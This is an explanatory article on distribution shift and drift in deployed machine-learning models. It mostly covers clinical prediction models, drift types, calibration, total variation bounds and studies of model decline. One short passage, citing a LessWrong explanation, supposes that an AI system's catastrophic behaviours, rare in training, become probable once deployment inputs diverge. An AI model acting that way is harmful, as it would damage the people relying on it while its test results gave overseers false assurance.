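# Whether the inputs of deployed AI systems can stay within the training distribution over time

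## Training data, deployment and the assumption that they match

Machine-learning systems learn from examples gathered in one period and then process inputs that arrive later. Developers treat the training examples as draws from a probability distribution, called the training distribution. The deployment distribution is the distribution of inputs the system receives in use, and it can change from day to day. Any difference between the two is called distribution shift, and drift is distribution shift that develops over time. A stream of inputs is in-distribution when it comes from the training distribution, though people also apply the term more loosely to a single input. Developers usually estimate how well a system will work by testing it on data from the training distribution, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely later inputs resemble earlier ones.

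### A hospital model, from records to ward

Hospitals use early-warning models to find ward patients whose condition is about to worsen. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, built from the records of 901,491 admissions to seven Illinois hospitals between 2006 and 2022. Each input, conventionally written X, consists of 97 items from these records, such as age, heart rate, blood pressure, laboratory values and nurses' observations. The outcome, Y, is whether the patient soon afterwards died on the ward or moved to intensive care. Training is the search for a rule that predicts Y well from X. In eCARTv5 the rule is a large collection of decision trees, and an algorithm adjusted their branching points until the predictions fitted the recorded outcomes.

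A good fit to old records is weak evidence that a model will work on new patients, because a program that memorized every record would fit them perfectly and have no basis for scoring new patients. Developers therefore set some cases aside before training and test the finished model on them, which is called held-out testing. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, distinguishes this from temporal validation, which uses a later period in the same health system, and from external validation, which uses another institution. Churpek and colleagues used external validation at 21 hospitals in Florida, Wisconsin, Connecticut and Rhode Island, and part of it ran live in 2023 and 2024. Deployment is routine use, in which the model runs alongside the hospital's record system and produces a new score whenever a new value comes in, and staff act on the scores.

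### What a held-out test establishes

The mathematics of held-out testing assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means that every case, whether in training, testing or later use, comes from the same distribution. "Independent" means that no case carries information about any other. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, assumes by default that old and new data come from the same distribution in every problem it discusses.

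Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will deteriorate, and the model gets 8% of 15,000 held-out patients wrong. The hospital cares about the true error rate, which is the chance of a mistake on a new patient from the same distribution. An inequality that Hoeffding published in 1963 shows that, with n independent test cases, the chance that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). For n = 15,000 and t = 0.01, that is about 5%, so the hospital can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 9%. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* explains. Cutting it to half a percentage point would therefore take 60,000 patients.

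The inequality holds for any model, because it doesn't depend on the model's inner workings, but it does have conditions. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) states the theorem for test cases that are drawn independently from the training distribution and have no connection with the training set. Hospital data fit the independence condition poorly, since one patient yields many predictions. The retrospective data for eCARTv5 contain a median of 46 observations per admission, so the raw count of scores greatly overstates the amount of independent evidence. Churpek and colleagues checked for this by resampling and got similar results. Reusing a test set also weakens the guarantee, because developers who choose a second model based on the first one's test score are using information from the test set to make that choice.

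Careful testing can deal with both of these problems, but not with a change in the distribution itself. If all the test patients date from 2022, adding more of them gives a more precise error rate for 2022 patients but leaves the rate for 2026 patients unknown. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) notes that held-out results in general can look strong even as a model fails on future data. No guarantee is possible without some assumption about how old and new data are related. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme example in which the inputs stay the same but every right answer flips, so nothing in the inputs would reveal the change.

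### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every combination of readings and outcome among the hospital's patients. It can be factored in two ways. The first is P(X), how common each set of readings is, multiplied by P(Y|X), the probability of deterioration given those readings. The second is P(Y), how common deterioration is, multiplied by P(X|Y), how common each set of readings is among patients who are about to deteriorate and among those who are not. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) classifies shifts by which of these factors changes and which stays fixed.

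In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of each outcome for a given input, P(Y|X), stays the same. Suppose the hospital begins to admit more patients from nursing homes, one of the groups for which *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* reports shifts in real hospital data. The ward now has more frail eighty-year-olds, but an eighty-year-old with a given set of readings faces the same risk as before. A model that had learned P(Y|X) perfectly would still predict that risk correctly. Real models learn P(Y|X) poorly for kinds of patients who were scarce in the training data, and covariate shift can make those patients more common.

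Label shift is a change in P(Y) with P(X|Y) fixed, meaning that the outcome becomes more or less common while the typical inputs for each outcome stay the same. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia model trained in August, on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. By January, it is flagging 5% of patients. For the deterioration model, a bad influenza winter might double the share of patients who deteriorate, from 3% to 6%, without changing the warning signs. By Bayes' rule, readings that indicated a 20% risk in summer would now indicate a risk of about 34%, but the model would still predict 20% unless someone updated it. Developers sometimes create label shift on purpose. Churpek and colleagues removed uneventful cases until half of their training examples ended in deterioration, although only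 a few in a hundred admissions do, because tree-based models can learn poorly when the outcome is rare.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), so that the right answer, or its probability, changes for the same input. The deterioration model is exposed to it because hospital policy partly determines which patients are transferred to intensive care. If the hospital opens more intensive-care beds and doctors begin to transfer patients earlier, the same readings will lead to a transfer more often, even though the patients are no sicker.

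These categories overlap in practice. The influenza winter also changed P(Y|X), solely because the frequency of the outcome changed, and Holzinger and Colletti note that the different forms of drift rarely occur in isolation. The terms also vary between authors. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020), for instance, uses "label shift" for changes in P(Y|X), with differences in treatment policy as its example. Such changes are more commonly called concept drift.

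### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

Researchers often report the performance of a deterioration model as its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates than to a randomly chosen patient who does not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every predicted risk would not change it.

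Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives each patient in a group a 10% risk of deteriorating, about 10 in 100 of them will deteriorate. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) show how much this can matter by discussing two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that were compared on two million British patients. The models ranked patients almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated and, at the traditional threshold of 20% risk, would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention. NICE Framingham overestimated risk and would select 206.

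A model can become miscalibrated while still ranking cases as well as before, and label shift is the clearest example. Lipton and colleagues prove that under label shift, a fixed model's outputs keep the same distribution within each outcome group. AUROC compares a random member of one group with a random member of the other, so it does not change. In the influenza winter, the deterioration model would rank patients as well as before but understate their risks.

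Something similar happened in a real hospital system, although label shift may not have been the cause. Kopanitsa followed four clinical AI systems for 18 to 24 months of use, during which nobody changed the models or their decision thresholds. One, System A, predicted transfers to intensive care within 24 hours and made 1.24 million predictions for about 105,000 patients.

| System A | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
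|---|---|---|---|
| Validation before deployment | 0.82 | 1.01 | 0.02 |
| First six months of use | 0.81 | 0.88 | −0.18 |
| Later use | 0.78 | 0.71 | −0.36 |

The ideal slope is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. The ideal intercept is 0, and a negative value means that the model overestimates risk overall. In the first six months, the fall in AUROC could have been sampling noise, but the fall in the slope was well outside the margin of error. Staff worked from a list of patients above a risk threshold, and miscalibration changes which patients appear on such a list. The AUROC did eventually fall, but anyone monitoring it alone would have noticed the problem late.

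A change in the inputs does not always reduce a model's accuracy much. The patients in the live test of eCARTv5 had a median age of 66, compared with 61 in the training data, and 3.8% of them had COVID-19, compared with 0.5%. The model's AUROC was still 0.828, only slightly below the 0.834 that Churpek and colleagues had measured on older records from the same hospitals. Sometimes it is hard to tell whether accuracy has fallen. In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused the alerts of a widely used sepsis model after nurses complained that there were too many. Distribution shift may have made the model worse, but *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* raises the possibility that many of the extra alerts were correct, because more than a quarter of the COVID-19 patients hospitalized in the first wave went to intensive care or died.

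### Frozen and retrained models

System A was a frozen model, one whose parameters nobody updates after deployment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, calls such an algorithm "locked". *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* quotes the FDA's definition, under which a locked algorithm gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. Freezing a model therefore keeps its answer to a given input the same, but does not ensure that the answer remains right.

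The alternative is to retrain the model periodically on newer data. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* compares retraining with leaving the model unchanged, using a model that predicts at emergency triage which patients the hospital will admit. A version frozen after 2016–2017 averaged an AUROC of 0.875 over simulated use from 2018 to 2023, slightly above the 0.860 on its training data. But its average daily error in forecasting beds rose to 7.42, from 0.04 on the training data, where a low error is expected. The AUROC could stay high because it measures how well the model ranks patients, whereas a bed forecast depends on predicting the right total. Retraining every six months gave an AUROC of 0.893 and retraining every quarter gave 0.892, so the more frequent updates did not improve the AUROC.

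Regulators have had to accommodate retraining. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a manufacturer can describe planned modifications in advance, along with the methods for making and validating them and an assessment of their risks. If the agency authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new submission for each. The FDA issued the current version of the guidance in August 2025. Retraining replaces the training distribution with a more recent one, but it has no direct effect on which patients arrive. The new version stays fixed until the next update, while the patient population keeps changing.

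People who work on AI safety apply the same framework to a system's behavior as well as its error rate. According to an explanation on the forum LessWrong, developers can expect good average performance while deployment inputs stay statistically similar to training inputs, but catastrophic behaviors that were very rare on the training inputs can become probable as the two diverge.

The in-distribution safety argument is that a system will behave well in use because it behaved well when tested on inputs from its training distribution, and the inputs it receives in use will come from that distribution too. If the inputs leave the training distribution, the good test results no longer support that conclusion, even if the system continues to behave well.

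## What it means for inputs to lie within the training distribution

A claim that a system's inputs are in-distribution can mean at least four things, and some can be true while others are false. Farquhar and Gal warn in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not* that researchers use the opposite term, "out-of-distribution", ambiguously, so people may mistake a method that works only in limited cases for general progress.

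The claim that inputs lie within the training distribution can be read in four ways. The strictest reading is an exact match, in which the stream of inputs has the same distribution that the training examples came from. A weaker reading is closeness, which lets the two distributions differ a little. Both describe a stream of inputs, so they can't apply to one patient or one sentence. The other two readings apply to single inputs. An input lies in the support if the training distribution gives it any probability, however small. An input resembles the training data if it is near some of the training examples in the features that the model uses.

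### Why an exact match does not last

The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines test data as in-distribution if their inputs and outcomes have the same joint distribution as in training, and as out-of-distribution otherwise. Even trivial changes over time can violate this condition. If every hospital record includes its date and the training records end in 2022, then every record from 2026 contains a value that never occurred in training, even if nothing about the patients has changed.

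Deleting the date only partly helps, because the rest of the input also contains clues to it. *Dating Texts without Explicit Temporal Cues* (2012) describes models that estimate dates from wording alone. On Wikipedia's descriptions of events between 500 BC and 2010, the best model had a median error of 21 years. The name of a drug that reached the market in 2024 would date a hospital record much more precisely.

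A deeper objection is that an exact match assumes there is a distribution to match. *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2024) accepts this assumption as a useful idealization in very stable settings, such as gambling devices, but argues against it in social ones. On that view, a lender can compare last year's applications with this year's, but neither set is a sample from some fixed source. Engineers can still measure how much two sets of records differ, and that is mostly what they do.

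### Total variation distance

One standard measure of closeness is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to any one event. For distributions P and Q,

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

The total variation distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no overlap. Suppose a hospital sorts its patients into three age bands. In the training data, 50% were under 65, 30% were between 65 and 80, and 20% were over 80. Now the shares are 40%, 32% and 28%. The distance is the largest change in the probability of any event. Here that is the fall of 10 percentage points in the share of patients under 65, so the distance is 0.10. Adding up the three changes (10, 2 and 8 points) and halving the total gives the same answer.

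The distance also measures how well someone can guess which group a patient came from. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a patient is drawn at random from the old group or the new one, and the guesser sees only the patient's age band. The best possible guesser will be right with probability (1 + TV)/2, which here is 55%. *The matrix-vector complexity of Ax=b* (2026), a numerical analysis paper that reviews this material, gives this rule and also states that applying any function to the data cannot increase the distance. Adding detail to the description can therefore increase the distance but never reduce it. If the hospital adds the date of admission to the age band, the distance jumps from 0.10 to 1.

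### How much the loss can rise

Total variation distance matters here because it limits how much worse a model can become. A loss is a penalty for each prediction, such as 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a mistake. Let ℓ(z) be the model's loss on a case z, which consists of an input and its outcome, and suppose the loss always lies between 0 and 1. Let P be the joint distribution in training and Q the joint distribution in deployment. The change in average loss is

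average loss under Q − average loss under P = Σ (Q(z) − P(z)) ℓ(z),

where the sum runs over all possible cases. Cases that have become rarer add nothing to the sum or reduce it, because the loss is never negative. A case that has become more common adds at most Q(z) − P(z), because the loss is never above 1. If A is the set of all cases that have become more common, the whole sum is at most Q(A) − P(A). Since A is an event, this is at most TV(P, Q). The average loss in deployment therefore exceeds the average loss on the training distribution by no more than the total variation distance.

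If the deterioration model is wrong about 8% of patients from the training distribution and the distance is 0.10, it will be wrong about at most 18% in deployment. The distance has to cover outcomes as well as inputs. According to *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020), the distance between the inputs alone is enough only under covariate shift. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) deal with this by adding a separate term for how much the right answers differ between the two settings. Their divergence is twice the total variation distance, so their theorem looks looser than the version in Tian's *Lecture 2* (2024), which uses the distance itself.

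The bound describes a worst case, since error rises by the full distance only if the model is right about every case that became rarer and wrong about every case that became more common. Ben-David and colleagues call the measure overly strict because it takes the maximum over every conceivable event, while a given kind of model can make only certain patterns of mistakes. The bound also adds the distance to the original error rate, so a distance of 0.01 is small compared with an error rate of 8% but 10,000 times a failure rate of one in a million.

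### Why the distance is hard to estimate

A developer has to know the distance to use the bound, but for detailed inputs there isn't enough data to estimate it. Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Distance Approximation for Structured High-Dimensional Distributions via Learning*, review how many samples it takes to tell whether two unknown distributions are equal or differ by some set amount. If the distributions can have any shape, the number of samples grows at least as fast as the two-thirds power of the number of possible inputs. The eCARTv5 model takes 97 items per patient. Even if each item were only a yes or a no, there would be 2⁹⁷ possible records. The test would then need something like 3 × 10¹⁹ patients, while the model's developers had data from 901,491 admissions.

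Distributions with a simple structure require far fewer samples. The same work gives a method for bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions in many dimensions whose sample size grows only with the square of the number of variables, but a hospital would have to know that its records had this shape. Computation is a smaller obstacle, because an approximate distance is usually good enough, and *Total Variation Distance Estimation through Domain Reduction* (2026) gives an efficient approximation for mixtures of distributions of independent yes-or-no variables. Bhattacharyya, Gayen and Meel (2024), in *Total Variation Distance for Product Distributions is #P-Complete*, prove that calculating the distance exactly is as hard as a large class of intractable counting problems, even for two fully known distributions of independent yes-or-no variables.

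Developers can train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Ben-David and colleagues label old inputs 0 and new inputs 1, train a model to separate them, and calculate a distance from its error rate. If a classifier is right a fraction a of the time on equal numbers of old and new inputs, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 2a − 1.

Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, ran this kind of test on C4 and FineWeb, two collections of web text used to train language models. Both come from the same public archive of web pages and went through similar filtering. Two machine-learning researchers correctly identified which collection a passage came from 63% of the time, which implies a distance of at least 0.26. A small neural network was right 88% of the time, which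 raises the lower bound to 0.76. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, list markers and other formatting, the network's accuracy fell to 72%, which implies a distance of at least 0.45 between the texts without formatting.

Images show the same pattern. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a network to tell which of three large and varied image collections a picture came from, and it was right 84.7% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. As a check, they drew several pretend collections at random from a single real one, and the network could not learn any general way to tell these apart.

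A large distance can come with only a modest loss in performance. Mansour and Heckel trained one language model on C4 and another on FineWeb, then measured the perplexity of both on new text from C4. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. The model trained on C4 scored 30.5 and the one trained on FineWeb 34.2, about 12% worse. Perplexity has no upper limit, so the bound does not strictly apply to it, but the comparison gives a sense of how pessimistic the bound can be at a distance of 0.76.

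All these methods give only a lower limit on the distance, which matters for safety because the bound requires an upper limit. If a classifier cannot separate this year's patients from last year's, a better classifier might, just as the network found differences that the two researchers had missed. Measures that compare one variable at a time, such as the population stability index used in credit scoring, also give only a lower limit.

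### Support and missing mass

Requiring each input to lie in the support is much less demanding than requiring closeness. The support condition matters most for a common remedy for covariate shift, in which developers give more weight to training cases that have become more frequent. The weight is the ratio of a case's new probability to its old one, which is undefined if the old probability was zero. The correction therefore works only if the support of the new distribution lies inside that of the old one. It also requires the labeling to be the same in both, which Mohri states as an assumption in *Advanced Machine Learning*.

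However, the support is a very permissive standard of familiarity. If a developer models heart rate as a bell curve, the support is the entire number line, so it includes a heart rate of 5,000 beats per minute. A stream of inputs can also stay within the support while, as a whole, looking nothing like the training data. For example, if a ward admitted only patients identical to the most typical one in the training data, every input would lie within the support, but the stream would have none of the training data's variety.

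No finite set of records shows where the support ends, but records can be used to estimate the missing mass, which is the probability that the next input is of a kind that has not appeared in the sample. Good (1953) published a simple estimate of it in *The population frequencies of species* and gave Alan Turing much of the credit. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations.

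Suppose an emergency department records why its last 20 patients came in. Six had chest pain, five had a fever, four had fallen and two had abdominal pain. There was also one rash, one nosebleed and one burn. Three reasons appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next patient will have a reason not yet on the list is 3/20, or 15%.

*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) explains why this works. If we take one patient off the list and that patient's reason doesn't appear among the other 19, the patient would have been a surprise. Repeating this for all 20 patients gives three surprises, from the rash, the nosebleed and the burn. Each trial imitates a new patient arriving, but with a list of 19 instead of 20, which makes the estimate very slightly too high on average.

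Twenty patients are too few to estimate the missing mass precisely. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61 divided by the number of observations, which means a typical error of about 17 percentage points for 20 patients and 0.6 points for 15,000. Very small missing masses remain difficult to estimate at any sample size. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no estimator can get within a fixed percentage of the true value for every distribution.

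The estimate also depends on observations being independent. Pananjady and colleagues consider a sequence in which each observation usually repeats the one before it. If it repeats 90% of the time and otherwise comes from a very large set of equally common kinds, unseen kinds can make up more than three-quarters of the probability, while the Good-Turing estimate of that share averages 10% or less. Hospital records have this problem because a patient with a unique condition may contribute dozens of readings, so the condition is not counted as seen only once. Counting patients instead of readings largely avoids the error.

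Missing mass means that new kinds of input are not in themselves a sign of drift. In the emergency department, about 15% of new patients would come in for a reason not seen before even if the distribution never changed. A related formula, the Good-Toulmin estimate, predicts how many new kinds will appear in a further batch of observations. According to *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026), it works well for batches up to the size of the original sample but can become unstable for larger ones. Both estimates assume that the distribution stays the same, so if new kinds arrive much faster than predicted, the distribution has probably changed.

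The estimated missing mass depends on what counts as a kind. It is close to 100% if a kind is an exact combination of 97 readings, because nearly every patient is then unique, and zero if the only kinds are "under 65" and "65 or over".

### Resemblance and the convex hull

Judging whether an input resembles the training data requires a rule for how close it must be to the training examples. One possible rule is that it must lie inside their convex hull. If each example is a point whose coordinates are its features, the convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every point. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Under this rule, a model interpolates when a new point is inside the hull, which should be easy, and extrapolates when the point is outside. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) proposes the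 hull as a test, but notes that it becomes useless once there are more dimensions than examples.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that this problem arises much sooner. A point is outside the hull if it lies beyond all the training points in even one direction, and adding dimensions adds directions in which this can happen. They cite a theorem that, for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull as d grows unless the number of training points exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d. For 97 dimensions, that is around 4 trillion. Real data do not fill a ball evenly, so they also tested three standard image collections. They described each image by features from a trained network, picked some of the features at random, and counted how many test images fell inside the hull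 of the training images.

| Number of features | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR (small photographs) | ImageNet (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| 20 | 52% | 21% | 26% |
| 30 | 14% | 0% | 1% |

Even when each image was described with 30 features instead of the full 512, nearly all the test images were outside the convex hull of the training images. Yet the test images came from the same collections as the training images, so they were about as in-distribution as real data can be. Since networks classify such images well, Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull is a poor predictor of whether a model will succeed.

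In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replies that Balestriero and colleagues measured the hull in the wrong space. Images have thousands of pixels but vary in far fewer independent ways. If two training points are at the ends of an arc, their hull is the straight line joining them, so the points between them along the arc are outside it. Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the 128 numbers in a network's last hidden layer and found that four or eight numbers were enough to preserve its accuracy. In that compressed description, most test images were inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues had considered curved data of this kind and pointed out that the hull depends on the flat space around the curve, which can have many dimensions. Both results can be correct, because they concern different descriptions of the same images.

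The two sides agree that the hull is a poor test. When Bonnasse-Gahot kept 16 dimensions, about half of the test images were inside the hull, and distance to the nearest training image predicted correct answers better than whether an image was inside the hull. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) also found that distance gives information that hull membership doesn't, since real test images lie outside the hull but much closer to it than images with shuffled pixels do. Bonnasse-Gahot's experiments used small networks on digits and small photographs, so they are limited evidence about today's largest models.

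Measuring an input's distance from the training data makes resemblance a matter of degree, but it still requires choosing which features to compare. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) measures how far a picture is from its nearest training image in two ways, by what it shows and by how it looks, and divides each scale into eight levels. A picture of a familiar animal in strange lighting would be near the training images in content but far from them in appearance.

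If we use a model's own features to judge whether an input lies within the training distribution, we may miss what is unusual about the input, because the model learns the features that its task rewards. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier that has only learned to tell cats from dogs. It may confidently label an airplane as a cat or a dog, because nothing in its training required it to separate animals from aircraft.

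### Three hard cases

A sentence that nobody has written before can still lie within the training distribution. Most long sentences in any collection appear only once, so the missing mass for whole sentences (the probability that the next one drawn is not already in the collection) is close to 1. A stream that matched the training distribution exactly would therefore be full of new sentences, much as search engines keep receiving new queries. A new sentence lies in the support if the training distribution gives some probability to every sequence of words, but not if it covers only sentences that people have already written. It will usually resemble the training data in vocabulary and grammar.

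It is hard to find text that is clearly unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the web. *OODBench* (2026) likewise finds the boundary of the training distribution ill-defined for models trained on vast collections of images and text. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training a small model only on correctly spelled stories and then adding typos. An input's context may matter more than its wording. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes users' goals and the form of the interaction in a language model's deployment distribution. For example, "Delete the old files" is an ordinary sentence, but it may have been rare in training as an instruction to a system able to carry it out.

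Suppose that one patient in 200 has a new infection with familiar symptoms, such as fever, cough and low oxygen, and that nothing else has changed. These patients' readings lie in the support of the training distribution and resemble those of ordinary pneumonia patients. The total variation distance between the training and deployment distributions is at most 0.005, so by the bound, the average error can rise by no more than half a percentage point. The model could still be wrong about every patient who has the new infection.

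If these patients' readings look like those of any other pneumonia patients, no check on the readings would single them out. If the hospital then adds a laboratory test for the new virus to its records, the same patients acquire a value that never occurred in training, and they fall outside the support of the training distribution. Whether an input counts as unfamiliar also depends on the model's task. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most research on detecting unfamiliar inputs looks for new classes, and the application has to determine what counts as the distribution. The infection is a new class for a model that names diagnoses, but not for one that predicts only whether a patient will deteriorate.

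The last case is a loan application that has not changed. Two people apply a year apart with the same income, debts and employment history, but unemployment has risen in between, and the chance of default for such applicants has gone from 5% to 10%. Suppose every other applicant's chance of default has also doubled, and the mix of applications is the same as before. Judged by the inputs alone, all four readings are satisfied, because the match is exact, the distance is zero, and every application is in the support and looks like earlier ones, but the model's risk estimates are now half what they should be.

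The change appears only when outcomes are included. For each application, default has become 5 percentage points more likely and repayment 5 points less likely, so the joint distance is 0.05. If a model predicted repayment for everyone, its error rate would rise from 5% to 10%, the largest increase the bound allows. This kind of change is concept drift, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls concept shift. Ben-David and colleagues expected the labeling term in their bound to be small in practice, but here it accounts for the entire increase in error.

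Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide a fall in performance into parts due to familiar but harder cases, a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes, and cases that were rare or absent in training. Their method would attribute all of the lender's losses to the changed relationship, but the lender could apply it only after waiting to see which of the new borrowers defaulted.

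## Drift in medical prediction models

Hospitals usually find out whether a prediction was right sooner than lenders do, often within days or weeks, so medicine has good records of how models perform over time when they are not updated. Some models became less accurate within months of deployment, while others ranked patients as well after several years as they had at the start.

### Four systems in one organization

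Kopanitsa's study gives the clearest account of decline. It covers four systems in one large healthcare organization and excludes any that staff retrained or adjusted. System A, discussed earlier, predicts transfers to intensive care. System B estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. System C helps doctors in outpatient clinics make diagnoses from laboratory results and records, and System D uses measurements from CT and MR scans to predict bad outcomes within 30 days.

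| System | AUROC: validation | First six months | Later | Calibration slope: validation | First six months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

All four systems ended with a lower AUROC and a lower calibration slope than they had at validation. Kopanitsa concludes that calibration fails before ranking does, which fits Systems A and B well. In the first six months, System B's slope fell by 0.13 while its AUROC fell by only 0.01. The conclusion fits System D less well, because its AUROC ultimately fell by 0.07, more than any other system's, although its slope stayed closest to 1. A hospital that monitored only calibration would have underestimated System D's decline.

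### Missing and late data

To find what changed alongside the decline, Kopanitsa also compared each system's calibration slope over time with the patients' demographics, the frequency of the outcome, the share of input fields that were empty when the model made its prediction, and the delay before data reached the model. For System A, the standardized coefficient, which puts these measures on a common scale, was −0.42 for empty fields, −0.35 for delay and −0.05 for demographics. The coefficient for demographics could not be distinguished from zero in any of the four systems.

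The likely reason is that a model's prediction depends on the patient's record, which can change even when the patient does not. In Systems A and B, the fields increasingly left empty were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and notes that staff fill in as they work. Suppose a hospital moves its blood tests to a busier laboratory and results arrive two hours later. The patients are the same age and just as sick, but the model must predict without the latest results. Statistics on the patients' age and sex would show no change.

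The meaning of a missing value can also change. If doctors order a lactate test only when they suspect sepsis, a missing lactate value is a sign of lower risk. If the hospital later orders the test for everyone, a missing value may mean only that the result is late. This is concept drift, because the same recorded input now corresponds to a different risk.

A hospital can also count empty fields as soon as the model runs, whereas confirmed outcomes took 3 to 14 days to arrive for System B and 2 to 8 weeks for System C.

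This evidence is suggestive but thin. Monthly data over 18 to 24 months give at most about two dozen points per system, and anything that rose steadily over that time would correlate with a falling slope. Kopanitsa's pooled analysis included time as a separate factor, and the changes in the data came before or alongside the decline, but Kopanitsa does not claim to show causation. The study also did not model treatment prompted by an alert, which can alter the outcome. All four systems belong to one organization, and because Kopanitsa anonymized them, outsiders can't check which changes in software or working practice affected the results. Kopanitsa warns against treating the rates of decline as universal.

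### Laboratory tests in Toronto

The Toronto study *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, by Subasri and colleagues, examines changes whose dates are known. It uses the records of 143,049 patients on general medical wards at seven hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Every 24 hours, its model predicted whether a patient would die in the hospital within the next two weeks, using 91 items such as laboratory results, imaging reports and blood transfusions.

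Subasri and colleagues built a detector that looks for shift without needing to know the outcomes. It compares two groups of records, such as admissions before and after a change in a laboratory test. Comparing all 91 items at once would require a great deal of data, so the detector reduces each record to a single prediction, using a neural network trained on the first group to predict death. A statistical test called maximum mean discrepancy then checks whether the predictions differ more between the groups than within them. If the difference is larger than chance would plausibly produce, the detector reports a shift. The researchers repeated the test with increasingly large samples to see how many patients it needed. To follow changes over time, they applied it to a moving 14-day window.

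They chose this method because it performed best on artificial shifts, created by adding random noise to the records or swapping features. Its main weakness is that it can detect only changes that affect the network's outputs. If the same kinds of patients kept arriving but became more likely to die, the method would detect no change.

At one hospital, the detector found shifts when doctors began ordering fewer BNP tests, which help diagnose heart failure, and fewer D-dimer tests, which help rule out blood clots. One decline began around 2015 and the other around 2018, though the article is inconsistent about which came first. The model became less accurate for several groups of patients. Its AUROC fell by 0.12 for people with respiratory diseases, and the drop in BNP testing coincided with a fall of 0.26 for people with nervous system diseases.

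Changing the test itself had less effect. In February 2015, two other hospitals replaced their test for troponin, a protein that signals heart muscle damage, with a more sensitive one. The detector found no shift, so the upgrade was probably harmless for this model, which uses many other inputs. It might have affected a model built specifically to detect heart attacks.

### Models that kept their accuracy

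Several equally large studies found little or no loss of ranking accuracy. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury on older records from two German hospitals and tested them on later ones. At the community hospital, the AUROC for kidney injury was 0.905 in 2018 and 0.907 in 2021. For sepsis it fell from 0.963 to 0.956, and for delirium from 0.976 to 0.962. The differences between years were not statistically significant there or at the other hospital, which specializes in heart disease and diabetes.

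The alert rate was less stable. At the community hospital, the share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although sepsis was equally common in both years. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues link the increase to longer records, with more observations per patient. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it can stay high while false alarms increase. The researchers also weighed correct alerts against false ones and found no significant loss of clinical usefulness at the thresholds they considered relevant.

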